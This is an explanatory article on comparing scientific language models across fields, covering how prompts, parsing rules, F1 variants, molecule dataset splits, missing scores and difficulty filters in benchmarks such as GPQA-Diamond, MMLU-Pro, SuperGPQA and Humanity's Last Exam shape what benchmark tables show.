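# Comparing language models on scientific tasks across fields: why benchmark tables are hard to read

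## What does a table of scientific language models compare?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing words or the words that come next. A scientific language model is one trained on scientific text or data, or adapted to them. *A Survey of Pre-trained Language Models for Processing Scientific Text* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes models trained on scientific text or on strings of symbols that represent molecules, but excludes general models that were only fine-tuned for one scientific task. By this definition, it counts over 110 models from 2019 to 2023, most of them for biomedicine.

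Of these, 91 were encoders like BERT, which Google released in October 2018. An encoder reads a whole passage at once and turns it into numbers, which a small added layer can use to sort or label the text. It is trained to fill in missing words, such as "penicillin" in a phrase about a case of anaphylaxis. SciBERT was trained this way on research papers in general, and BioBERT on biomedical ones. Encoders are good at marking up text but poorly suited to writing it. Decoders produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a user can ask them a question and read the answer. Galactica, a decoder from 2022, had 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), compared with SciBERT's 110 million.

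*A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) continues the history with models tuned to follow instructions, starting in 2022, and agents, starting in 2023. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as search engines or laboratory software. It plans a task, carries out the steps and revises them. Tests have broadened as the models have developed, and *SciWorkBench* (2026) covers whole workflows in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, from a hypothesis and raw data to a conclusion and its revision.

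Tables of scientific models often include general-purpose models too, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. When the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested a range of models with its evaluation toolkit, *SciEvalKit* (2025), the highest scores went to general-purpose models, not science-tuned ones. A few months later, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) presented a large scientific model and a table in which it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on six of nine scientific benchmarks. The two results need not conflict, since the two teams mostly picked different tests. Developers use such tables to guide their work and market their models. Regulators also rely on benchmarks, for example to classify general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*

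### The vocabulary of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and explains their parts using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The *task* is the kind of problem a model has to solve, which in GSM8K is answering a word problem with a short free response. The *dataset* is the collection of problems and their reference answers. The *metric* is the rule that turns outputs into a number. GSM8K uses exact match, so an answer earns a point only if it is identical to the reference answer. *Modality* is the kind of data the model receives. For GSM8K this is text. Other models might receive a chest X-ray or the string CCO, which stands for ethanol.

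GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability that a test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

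*General scientific ability*, the most ambitious of these ideas, is a supposed single capacity that would raise performance in all scientific fields. If it exists, a model that improves at organic chemistry should tend to improve at reading climate data as well. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) uses a similar phrase differently, to mean an AI that can go through the whole cycle of inquiry, from the literature to the interpretation of experiments, as well and as flexibly as a human scientist. That definition lists what a system must be able to do, and whether a single capacity underlies those abilities is a separate, empirical question.

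### From a question to a cell in a table

GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. It is among the simplest science benchmarks to run, so it is a good example for tracing how a score is produced. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* covers most of the stages.

A benchmark's questions are a sample from a much larger set that its developers could have asked, and few developers draw that sample at random. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% took their questions only from readily accessible datasets.

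The evaluator then chooses the wording of the prompt that contains the question. Epoch AI compared four software libraries for running GPQA-Diamond and found four different templates. One ends with an invitation to think step by step. Another includes the same invitation but also requires a last line in a fixed format, and the other two leave the invitation out. The default temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token, is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

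Next, the evaluator chooses where to run the model and how long its replies can be. Many companies rent out access to the same open models, and some of them cut replies short. The model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens per reply to perform at its best on GPQA-Diamond. Several providers allow fewer, so Epoch AI dropped them from its comparison. An evaluator who didn't notice the limit would record wrong answers where the model had run out of tokens.

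Software now has to use a parsing rule to find the answer in what may be pages of reasoning. Under the public rule for *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a broader exam-style benchmark with up to ten options per question, the software searches for the words "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it tries a second pattern, and if that also fails, it picks an option at random. A model that solved a ten-option problem but stated the answer in a form that neither pattern matches would therefore be marked correct about one time in ten.

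Evaluators grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing one letter with the answer key. This kind of exact matching is by far the most common metric. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used it, alone or with other metrics. Free-text answers often need a human or a second language model to grade them, in which case the evaluator must also choose the grader.

The score is the average mark across the 198 questions, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. Evaluators choose how many runs to average, usually between 8 and 32 according to Epoch AI. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, the score ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions those differences were not statistically significant.

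Tables often average a second time, across benchmarks, and few readers will notice the choice of weights. *SciEvalKit* computes an overall text score as the plain mean of four capability scores, each itself a mean over benchmarks. The "hypothesis generation" score comes from only one benchmark, ResearchBench, which therefore counts for a quarter of the total. The "knowledge understanding" score averages at least six, so a chemistry test like ChemBench counts for about a twenty-fourth or less. This weighting can decide a ranking. Claude 4.5 Sonnet has an overall score of 44.7 and Claude 4.1 Opus 38.6, but Sonnet leads because of ResearchBench, where it scored 56.1 against 29.5. Without that benchmark, the means are 40.9 for Sonnet and 41.6 for Opus. *ChemInsight* (2026) makes a related complaint about chemistry benchmarks, that a single number hides which weakness is holding a model back.

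Finally, someone writing a survey or a rival model's paper copies the score into a table and decides which of the test conditions to include. The score itself is usually sound. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its standardized runs and found that most agreed closely. The conditions are easier to lose. In the results table of *MMLU-Pro*, every model saw five worked examples before each question except two Gemini models, which saw none. A note with the table records the exception, but a writer who copies only the 69.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro omits it. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a conference paper on engineering benchmarks, argues that a score depends on both the model and the evaluation pipeline. GPQA-Diamond gives that view considerable support, even though each item is only a question with four options.

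### Different fields, different tests

*A Comprehensive Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest attempt to compare scientific models. It covers over 260 models, with about 100 million to about 100 billion parameters, in fields from mathematics to geoscience. The survey makes a convincing case that developers in distant fields use related techniques. For example, SciBERT was trained to fill in missing words in papers, and the same method works on molecules, proteins and DNA when they are written as sequences of letters.

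The tests have much less in common. These are typical entries for six fields:

| Field | Example model | What the model receives | What its developers tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General science | SciBERT | text of papers | entity recognition, relation extraction, classification, parsing |
| Mathematics | WizardMath | text | question answering, word problems |
| Physics | astroBERT | text of astronomy papers | entity recognition |
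| Chemistry | Chemformer | molecule strings | reaction prediction, retrosynthesis, property prediction, molecule generation |
| Medicine | CheXzero | chest X-rays and text | image classification |
| Climate science | Pangu-Weather | series of past weather data | weather forecasting |

Entity recognition means marking the words that name things such as diseases or chemicals. Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients that would make it. Pangu-Weather takes in atmospheric data and puts out a forecast, so it is not a language model in the ordinary sense. Zhang and colleagues include it because its design draws on the same family of methods.

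Even models in the same field may have few tasks in common. SciBERT and Galactica are both in the table for general science. Galactica's entry lists question answering, link prediction, knowledge probing, quantitative reasoning, chemical name conversion, molecule classification and protein function prediction. The only possible overlap with SciBERT's four tasks is classification, but SciBERT classifies sentences and Galactica classifies molecules. CheXzero's entry also reads "classification", meaning finding signs of disease in an X-ray.

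The survey's summary tables list each model's modality, size, architecture, training data, training tasks and evaluation tasks, but no scores. They therefore can't show which model is best, and the authors do not promise that they will. For one chemistry model, ChemGPT, the evaluation tasks column contains only a dash. The authors note that they also left out studies that introduce a benchmark of scientific problems but test only general-purpose models on it. That was a reasonable way to limit the survey's scope in 2024, but it means the survey cannot show whether a specialized chemistry model was any better at chemistry than the general-purpose models of its day, which is the first question many readers will have. Adding scores from the original papers would help less than readers might hope, because those papers leave many gaps.

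### Three comparisons that look alike

People read a table of scores in three ways, often using more than one in the same sentence. Four rows and two columns from *Intern-S1-Pro* are enough to show the difference. Newer models have since overtaken the two models in these columns, so the figures serve only to illustrate how such a table works.

| Benchmark | Field | Intern-S1-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
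| SmolInstruct | chemistry | 74.8 | 58.3 |
| Biology-Instruction | biological sequences | 52.5 | 12.0 |
| MSEarth-MCQ | earth science | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| AIME-2025 | mathematics | 93.1 | 95.0 |

Comparing two models on one test means reading along a row, which is the comparison benchmarks are made for. Both models were tested on the same chemistry items with the same metric, and Intern-S1-Pro scored 16.5 points higher. The reason for a gap can still be unclear. Intern-S1-Pro leads by 40.5 points on Biology-Instruction, but its developers had trained it on the same underlying dataset as the specialized biology model that shares the benchmark's name. Some of that lead probably comes from training on this kind of question.

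*One model across fields.* Intern-S1-Pro scores 93.1 in mathematics and 74.8 in chemistry, but this doesn't show that the model is better at mathematics, because the two tests may not be equally hard. The mathematics score comes from the AIME, a set of 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. The chemistry score comes from SmolInstruct, a collection of 14 chemical tasks such as predicting the product of a reaction. The evaluators also let the model reason at length on the AIME but switched that mode off for SmolInstruct.

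The units may not match either. The biology score of 52.5 is an average over 21 tasks, and the model scored −1.30 on one of them, which concerns interactions between stretches of DNA. A percentage of correct answers can't be negative, so at least part of the average must come from another metric, perhaps a correlation coefficient.

*Two models across fields.* Somebody might set Intern-S1-Pro's 74.8 in chemistry against Gemini 3 Pro's 65.8 in earth science and call the first the stronger scientific model. Stated so baldly the mistake is obvious, but a survey that gives each model one score in its own field invites exactly this reading. A little arithmetic shows what the comparison contains. Write s(A, chemistry) for the score of model A on the chemistry test, and so on. Then

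s(A, chemistry) − s(B, earth) = [s(A, chemistry) − s(B, chemistry)] + [s(B, chemistry) − s(B, earth)]

With the numbers above, 9.0 = 16.5 + (−7.5). The first bracket is a fair comparison of two models on one test. The second compares one model across fields, where tests can differ in difficulty, conditions and units. Both brackets need model B's score on A's test, which exists here because one team ran both models on every test. For most pairs in a survey like that of Zhang and colleagues, that score doesn't exist. For some pairs it can't, because the models handle different inputs and outputs. WizardMath takes only text, so nobody can test it on chest X-rays, and CheXzero cannot write out the answer to a word problem.

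## Can the results in published papers be lined up?

Zhang and colleagues left scores out of their summary tables, but Ho and colleagues tried to use the numbers in the papers to chart how performance changed over time across 117 scientific language models.

The first obstacle was inconsistent naming. Some authors write EU-ADR and others EUADR for the same dataset, and the same task appears as "relation extraction" in one paper and "relation classification" in another. Ho and colleagues merged the duplicates they could find, which left 79 tasks and 337 datasets.

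A grid of the results, with a row for each model and a column for each dataset, would be at least 93% blank. The twenty most popular datasets have 269 entries between them. The twentieth has seven, so each of the other 317 has at most seven. Even the fullest column, NCBI-disease, has results for only 27 models. This dataset is a set of 793 abstracts in which a model usually has to mark the names of diseases. Four of the 27 models used the abstracts for a different task, matching each name to an entry in a database, so the 27 can't all be ranked together.

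Even so, authors reported that 49 of the 117 models beat earlier models or reached the state of the art. They tested 26 of these 49 on a single task, and 22 of the 49 on only one or two datasets. Such results don't necessarily add up to progress. On NCBI-disease, for example, no later model with BERT's architecture had overtaken BioBERT, which came out in January 2019.

Lining up results works better when many papers share a dataset, task and metric. In MedNLI, for example, a model is given pairs of medical sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first. Eighteen models have results on it, and the best score rose from 82.7 in April 2019 to 90.2 in 2022, with three other models setting records in between.

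### Two metrics with nearly the same name

The hallmarks of cancer are traits that cells acquire as they turn into tumours, such as resistance to cell death. For the Hallmarks of Cancer dataset, experts labelled 1,499 abstracts according to which of ten hallmarks each abstract discusses. It is the only classification dataset among the twenty most popular, so it should have been useful for comparing models.

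Ho and colleagues found F1 scores for BlueBERT, ouBioBERT, BioALBERT, Bio-LM, SciFive and BioReader, and micro-F1 scores for PubMedBERT, BioELECTRA, PubMedELECTRA, BioGPT and clinicalT5. Only BioLinkBERT had both, so 30 of the 66 pairs among these twelve models have no metric in common. The researchers drew two separate charts and wrote that it was hard to reach any reliable conclusion.

Both metrics start from three counts. For one hallmark, let TP be the number of abstracts that the model labels correctly, FP the number that it labels although the experts did not, and FN the number that it misses. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of the model's labels that are right. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of the experts' labels that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

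F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Each of the ten hallmarks has its own set of counts, and there are several ways to get a single score from them. Micro-F1 adds up the counts over all the hallmarks and applies the formula once, so common hallmarks dominate. Macro-F1 applies the formula to each hallmark separately and averages the results, so a rare hallmark affects the score as much as a common one. Another option is to compute an F1 for each abstract and average over abstracts. If a score is labeled only "F1", readers can't tell which of these averages it is.

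The choice can reverse a ranking. Here is an invented example with two hallmarks, a common one that applies to 60 abstracts and a rare one that applies to 10:

| | Common: TP, FP, FN | F1 | Rare: TP, FP, FN | F1 | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 54, 6, 6 | 0.90 | 2, 0, 8 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Model B | 48, 12, 12 | 0.80 | 8, 2, 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

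Model A's summed counts are 56 true positives, 6 false positives and 14 false negatives, so its micro-F1 is 112/132, or 0.85. Model B's are 56, 14 and 14, so its micro-F1 is 112/140, or 0.80. Both models find 56 of the 70 correct labels, but model A misses most of the rare ones and has a lower macro-F1 than model B. If one paper reported A's micro-F1 and another reported B's macro-F1, a survey writer would put A ahead by 0.05. If the papers had swapped metrics, B would be ahead by 0.18.

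BioLinkBERT's two scores can't be used to convert one metric to the other either, because the gap between the metrics depends on where a model makes its mistakes. In the example, the gap is 0.23 for A and zero for B. The real differences between models are much smaller than A's gap. On Hallmarks of Cancer, BlueBERT has an F1 of 87.3 and BioLinkBERT has 88.1.

### The BioALBERT scores

Some numbers are hard to use even when the metrics match. BioALBERT, a biomedical model from September 2020, has an average F1 of 94.7 on five entity recognition datasets. None of the later models that Ho and colleagues charted had matched it by 2023. BioALBERT's score on one of the five, JNLPBA, is 84.0, so the other four must average about 97.4 ((5 × 94.7 − 84.0)/4).

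Ho and colleagues suspect that BioALBERT's four high scores come from overfitting because its training data was too close to these datasets. They also suggest that later developers tried other architectures or weren't aiming for the highest score. That might explain why one or two later models fell short, but it is a weak explanation for why all of them did. And 84.0 is itself well above the 80.1 that BioLinkBERT, the best model with BERT's architecture, reached on JNLPBA in 2022. Ho and colleagues looked for papers that discuss the BioALBERT scores and found none. The model's weights are public, so someone could check the scores by running it, but Ho and colleagues left that to future work. Until someone does, a survey that includes BioALBERT shows years of stagnation in entity recognition, while one that omits it shows slow improvement, at least on JNLPBA.

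### Averages over incomplete rows

A common way to deal with blank cells is to average whatever each paper reports. Suppose that three models have these scores on four tests (the numbers are again invented):

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average of reported scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model P | 90 | 88 | 62 | 60 | 75 |
| Model Q | 86 | 84 | – | – | 85 |
| Model R | – | – | 66 | 64 | 65 |

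P scores four points higher than Q on both of the tests they share, and R scores four points higher than P on both of theirs. These direct comparisons suggest the order R, P, Q, but ranking the models by average gives the reverse. Q has the highest average only because its developers reported the two easy tests.

A more careful analyst would allow for difficulty. One simple model treats a score as the sum of the model's ability a and the test's easiness e:

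s(i, j) = a(i) + e(j)

Fitting this to the table puts P four points above Q and R four points above P, so R is eight points above Q, although no test has scores for both Q and R. The fit also estimates Q's missing scores as 58 on test 3 and 56 on test 4. These estimates are reasonable if the scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well Q would have done. If Q's developers ran tests 3 and 4, got 45 and 40, and left them out, the estimates are too high by 13 and 16 points. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and no formula can correct for the missing values without some assumption about why they are missing.

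Authors have many innocent reasons to skip a test. Ho and colleagues point out that developers can't easily adapt encoders to every kind of task. *BARTSmiles* (2022), which presents a language model for molecules, reports that many papers leave out ToxCast, a chemistry dataset with 617 separate prediction tasks, because of its size. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) omits one family of older methods from its main table because they ran out of memory on the two largest datasets. These gaps aren't random, because they depend on the model's design or the size of the test.

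A less innocent kind of selection is to publish only the tests that a new model wins, even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one and chance decides which of them scores higher on each of ten tests. The new model will win about five. If its developers publish only those five, their paper will show it winning every test. Nobody can tell from published results how often this happens, so the 49 reported wins are weaker evidence than they look.

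### One dataset name, several splits

Two papers can use the same dataset and metric but test their models on different examples, which can change their scores. This can happen with BBBP, a dataset in MoleculeNet, a popular collection of datasets on the properties of molecules. BBBP lists about 2,000 compounds and whether each can pass from the blood into the brain. Its users have to divide the compounds into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which is used to score it, and they may not all divide them the same way.

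The simplest way to divide molecules into training and test sets is at random. But chemists often make whole families of similar molecules, so a random split leaves close relatives of many test molecules in the training set. A scaffold split is meant to prevent this. Software removes each molecule's side chains, leaving a scaffold of rings and the links between them, and all molecules with the same scaffold go into the same set. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019), the paper behind the widely used D-MPNN model, argues that this is closer to real use because drug developers want predictions about new classes of molecules. It considers a split by date better still, with older compounds for training and newer ones for testing, but public datasets rarely record dates. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*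 (2026) adds splits by cluster, which group molecules by overall similarity.

*When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) measured the effect by training the same kind of model under both splits. The model received a molecule's fingerprint, a list of the small substructures it contains. These are the root-mean-square errors, so lower is better:

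| MoleculeNet dataset | Property | Random split | Scaffold split | Increase in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESOL | solubility in water | 1.083 | 1.492 | 38% |
| FreeSolv | energy change on dissolving in water | 1.701 | 3.107 | 83% |
| Lipophilicity | preference for octanol over water | 0.881 | 0.914 | 4% |

The increases range from 4% to 83%, so a survey writer has no standard correction to apply. The split can also change what a comparison shows. On FreeSolv, adding information about the molecule's three-dimensional shape clearly made predictions worse under the random split, raising the error to 2.008. Under the scaffold split, the error was 3.173 with this information and 3.107 without it, a difference that may be noise.

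The term "scaffold split" covers more than one procedure. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* distinguishes two. The deterministic version, which follows the original MoleculeNet paper, puts the rarest scaffolds in the test set and always produces the same split. The "balanced" version puts very large scaffold groups in the training set and distributes the rest at random. The difference is easy to miss in a methods section, but it greatly affects scores on BBBP. The table compares *MOLTOP*'s scores for the deterministic split with scores from *Instructor-inspired Machine Learning for Robust Molecular Property Prediction* (2023) for a random scaffold split. All scores are AUROC values, the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a randomly chosen compound that enters the brain above one that does not. Guessing gives 50.

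| Model | Deterministic scaffold split | Random scaffold split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D-MPNN | 71.0 | 91.9 |
| GROVER (large) | 69.5 | 94.0 |
| GEM | 72.4 | 95.3 |

Each model gains more than 20 points, while the three differ by less than four in either column. D-MPNN and GROVER also swap ranks, but scores on the random splits vary enough between draws that this may be chance.

A more recent paper, *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026), reports a much smaller drop. The AUROC of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, fell from 97.2 under a random split to an average of 95.9 over 200 scaffold splits. A deterministic rule would produce the same split every time, so these 200 splits must have involved some random assignment. The large drop on BBBP therefore seems to come from using the deterministic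 scaffold split, since AUROC fell only slightly with random scaffold splits.

*BARTSmiles* has a good example of how this affects a published table. Its new language model scores 0.74 on BBBP, while MoLFormer-XL, another language model for molecules, scores 0.937. The second score has an asterisk because the authors believe it came from a different split. The BBBP scores with an asterisk all lie between 0.91 and 0.94, and those without lie between 0.64 and 0.77. The authors had to guess in some cases because many papers don't specify the split.

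Even a clear statement in a paper may be wrong. The paper on the Attentive FP model says that it used scaffold splits for three datasets, including BBBP. *MOLTOP* reports that the published code used random splits for all three and did not contain the word "scaffold". Some papers contain scores from both kinds of split. *Synergistic Fusion of Graph and Transformer Features for Enhanced Molecular Property Prediction* (2023) uses scaffold splits for its main results and random splits for a comparison with three models whose developers had used random splits. This makes the comparison fairer, but anyone who copies a score from the paper has to check which table it came from.

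### Shared suites

The obvious remedy is to agree on the tests in advance. Biomedical researchers have built two suites for this purpose: BLUE, which has ten datasets covering five tasks, and BLURB, which has thirteen datasets covering six. Developers who report results for every dataset in a suite can't select only their best scores.

Few developers ran their models on BLUE or BLURB. Of the 117 models, Ho and colleagues found four with results on BLUE (BlueBERT, ouBioBERT, BioALBERT and BioELECTRA) and four with results on BLURB (PubMedBERT, BioELECTRA, PubMedELECTRA and BioLinkBERT). BioELECTRA is on both lists, so seven models have results on either suite. Ho and colleagues suggest that developers had little reason to run the suites because scores on many of the datasets were already high. Both suites also cover only biomedicine, so they were no use to developers of chemistry or climate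 models.

The suites may even have caused the confusion over metrics for Hallmarks of Cancer, since each seems to have prescribed its own. Three of the four BLUE models have an F1 score on that dataset, and all four BLURB models have a micro-F1 score. A shared suite makes its users' results comparable with each other, but not with results from a suite that has different rules.

### Running the models again

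If the published numbers don't match, researchers can run every model themselves. Papers that introduce new models often do this in part. *MolFM-Lite* (2026) retrained most of its rivals on its own scaffold splits, but copied the published scores for Uni-Mol, marked with a dagger, because Uni-Mol's training data were hard to reproduce. Its splits were also unusual. In BBBP, 5 of the 32 scaffolds in the test set also occur in the training set, which a strict scaffold split would not allow. The results are mostly comparable within that table, but the next paper will probably use different splits.

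*SciEvalKit* applies the same idea to many benchmarks. The toolkit loads each benchmark, sends its items to a model and scores the answers with the same code every time. It lists 23 benchmarks in six fields: life science, chemistry, earth science, materials science, physics and astronomy. Mathematics has no category of its own. The first results cover 14 of these benchmarks and appear in a paper last revised in January 2026. The team ran 19 models on the text benchmarks and 15 of those models on the image benchmarks.

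The toolkit's capability scores come from these benchmarks:

| Capability | Benchmarks in the first results |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge understanding | ChemBench, MaScQA, ProteinLMBench, ClimaQA, EarthSE, TRQA |
| Code generation | SciCode, AstroVisBench |
| Symbolic reasoning | CMPhysBench, PHYSICS |
| Hypothesis generation | ResearchBench |
| Multimodal perception | SLAKE |
| Multimodal understanding | SFE |
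| Multimodal reasoning | MSEarth |

Six of the seven scores rest on one or two benchmarks each, so the names of the capabilities are broader than what was tested. "Symbolic reasoning" consists entirely of physics problems, and "multimodal perception" of questions about medical images. In code generation, Qwen3-Max leads with 43.97, and *SciEvalKit* describes it as consistently the best. Its lead comes from AstroVisBench, a benchmark for astronomy code, where it scored 75.64 and the next model scored 48.12. On SciCode, which covers several sciences, it came third with 12.31, behind Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

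Rerunning solves the problem of mismatched papers quite well for the models it covers, but it covers few of those that Ho and colleagues surveyed. All 19 models can write out an answer, as the toolkit requires, whereas most of the surveyed models are encoders. Only one of the 19, Intern-S1, is a scientific language model. It has scores for the four text capabilities but none for individual benchmarks or for images, although its developers built it to handle images. Blank cells are therefore a problem here too, and they affect the model that readers of a survey of scientific models would most want to look up.

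Central evaluation also carries a risk, because an error in one place directly affects the rankings. ProteinLMBench has 944 questions with six options each, so blind guessing would give about 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.11%, which is one correct answer. A score that low is probably due to a technical failure, perhaps in how the software extracted the answers, rather than ignorance of proteins, but *SciEvalKit* gives no explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 also scored well below chance, with 4.34% and 6.04%.

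Gemini 2.5 Pro's average for knowledge understanding, which includes the 0.11 on ProteinLMBench, is 59.34, against 65.98 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Without ProteinLMBench, Gemini leads with an average of 71.19 to Qwen's 69.16.

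## Do tests with the same subject label measure the same thing?

Running every model with the same software makes scores on one benchmark comparable, but two benchmarks can still test different abilities even if both are labelled chemistry. In MMLU-Pro, about two thirds of the chemistry questions come from a website of worked problems, and most of the rest from college exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions. One of its chemistry questions describes a cascade of three ring-forming reactions, and the model has to name the type of each. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) had models work out a molecule's structure using data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, which hold clues to how its atoms are connected. A chemist or model good at one of these tasks may be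 bad at another.

### How four exams choose their questions

HLE, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and *SuperGPQA* (2025), an exam that covers 285 subfields, are all meant to be difficult. Their developers went about this in different ways:

| Benchmark | Questions | Source | Filter for difficulty | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | the older exam set MMLU, a problem website, two college-level sets | MMLU questions dropped if more than four of eight small models got them right | choice of up to ten |
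| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | experts | kept if both expert checkers were right and most non-experts wrong | choice of four |
| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | textbooks and websites | easy questions thinned out according to models' accuracy | choice of about ten |
| HLE | 2,500 | nearly 1,000 contributors | kept if leading models failed | 76% short answers, 24% choice of five or more |

*MMLU-Pro* started from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The filter removed 42% of the questions overall, but 16% in mathematics, 27% in chemistry and 50% in biology. The developers then added new problems, also unevenly across fields. In the final version, all of the health questions come from MMLU, compared with 63% of the mathematics questions and only 16% of the chemistry questions.

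A field's score therefore depends on where its questions came from. GPT-4o scored 76.1% in mathematics and 55.0% in engineering. Problems from the website make up 93% of the engineering questions, and the developers attribute the low engineering scores largely to these problems, which need long derivations. With a different mix of questions, engineering might have looked no harder than mathematics.

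GPQA's developers used people instead of models to set the difficulty. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts answered 65% of the full 448 questions correctly, while skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly despite having web access and spending over half an hour per question on average. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, so those checkers' answers can't serve as a neutral human score on Diamond.

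HLE and SuperGPQA differ most in how they treat questions that models get wrong. HLE contributors had to test each question on several leading models, and only questions the models couldn't answer went on to human reviewers. The SuperGPQA team treated a question as suspicious if several models chose the same wrong option, and had experts check it again. The team thought these shared errors often meant that the models had memorized faulty solutions from exercise websites. HLE also had expert reviewers, but its filter favours questions with wrong answer keys, since models will usually "fail" those too.

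The fields in HLE are very unequal in size. *ReThinker* (2026) counts 976 mathematics questions among the 2,158 text-only questions (45%). Biology and medicine together make up about 10%, so a model could improve a lot in biology and hardly change its overall HLE score.

### Recall and calculation

An exam question can test whether a model knows a fact, whether it can work something out, or both. MMLU-Pro doesn't separate these, but its paper reports how much reasoning helps. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step instead of answering directly, its score rose by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU. Knowledge still matters on MMLU-Pro, where annotators attributed 35% of a set of 120 wrong GPT-4o answers to missing knowledge, 39% to faulty reasoning and 12% to calculation errors.

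HLE also mixes recall and reasoning. One of its ecology questions is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Answering it mostly requires knowing the anatomy, whereas many of the mathematics questions need long arguments. SciKnowEval, a 2024 benchmark for biology, chemistry, physics and materials science, explicitly separates the two by sorting its questions into five levels, from memory through comprehension and reasoning to application.

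SuperGPQA records which questions need calculation or formal reasoning. In science, which includes mathematics, 66% of them do, compared with 3% in medicine. The developers also rated 43% of the science questions as hard but only 8% of the medical ones. This has a large effect on how models compare (scores in percent):

| Model | Science | Medicine | Easy questions | Hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
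| o3-mini (high effort) | 61.7 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 40.7 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 23.5 |

OpenAI trained o3-mini, but not GPT-4o, to reason at length before it answers. The likely reason o3-mini led in science but not in medicine is that it is good at calculation and knows fewer facts. Going by the labels alone, a reader would conclude instead that o3-mini is better at science than at medicine and that GPT-4o is the reverse. If SuperGPQA had taken its medical questions from drug dosing and epidemiology, which involve a lot of arithmetic, o3-mini might well have led in medicine too.

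The mix of questions also affects the overall ranking. GPT-4o trails o3-mini by 44.4 to 55.2 when scores are averaged over all questions, but leads by 48.8 to 48.3 when they are averaged over the 13 disciplines, many of which contain little calculation.

The SuperGPQA paper suggests that its easy and middle questions mainly test factual knowledge and its hard ones reasoning. The scores above fit this reading, but annotators based the difficulty ratings partly on how often models answered correctly, so "hard" also means hard for the models of early 2025.

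### Low scores by selection

HLE takes selection by model failure much further. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit questions, about 13,000 of which produced questions that the models failed. For multiple-choice questions, failing meant doing worse on average than random guessing. Human reviewers then chose the final set from the questions that remained.

A short calculation shows how strongly such a filter can lower scores. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability p on any one try, and that a question stays in the exam only if k independent tries all fail. A question then survives with probability (1 − p)^k, and the model's expected score on the surviving questions is

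Σ p(1 − p)^k / Σ (1 − p)^k

where the sums run over all the questions in the original pool. Now take an invented pool in which 60% of the questions are easy for the model (p = 0.95), 20% are medium (p = 0.5) and 20% are hard (p = 0.05):

| Failed tries required | Share of questions kept | Expected score on them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 68% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |
| 5 | 16% | 7% |

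The model and the pool of questions are the same in every row. The model's score falls from 68% to 7% because the filter removes nearly every question it can answer. The real filter used several different models instead of repeated tries by one, so its effect on each model is weaker to the extent that the models fail on different questions.

Song and colleagues' benchmark is an example with real models. It has 1,125 questions, and the best score in each of its four fields lies between 0.60 and 0.75. The team also collected the two questions from each type of task on which the top models made the most mistakes, 86 in total. Every model scored below 0.12 on these. GPT-5-pro did clearly better than GPT-5 and correctly answered nine questions that all the other models missed. Song and colleagues credit its longer reasoning. It may also have had an advantage if its own mistakes weren't used to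 choose the questions.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that HLE's low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. When HLE came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone could earn up to about 5% of the total, so GPT-4o's score is no better than chance.

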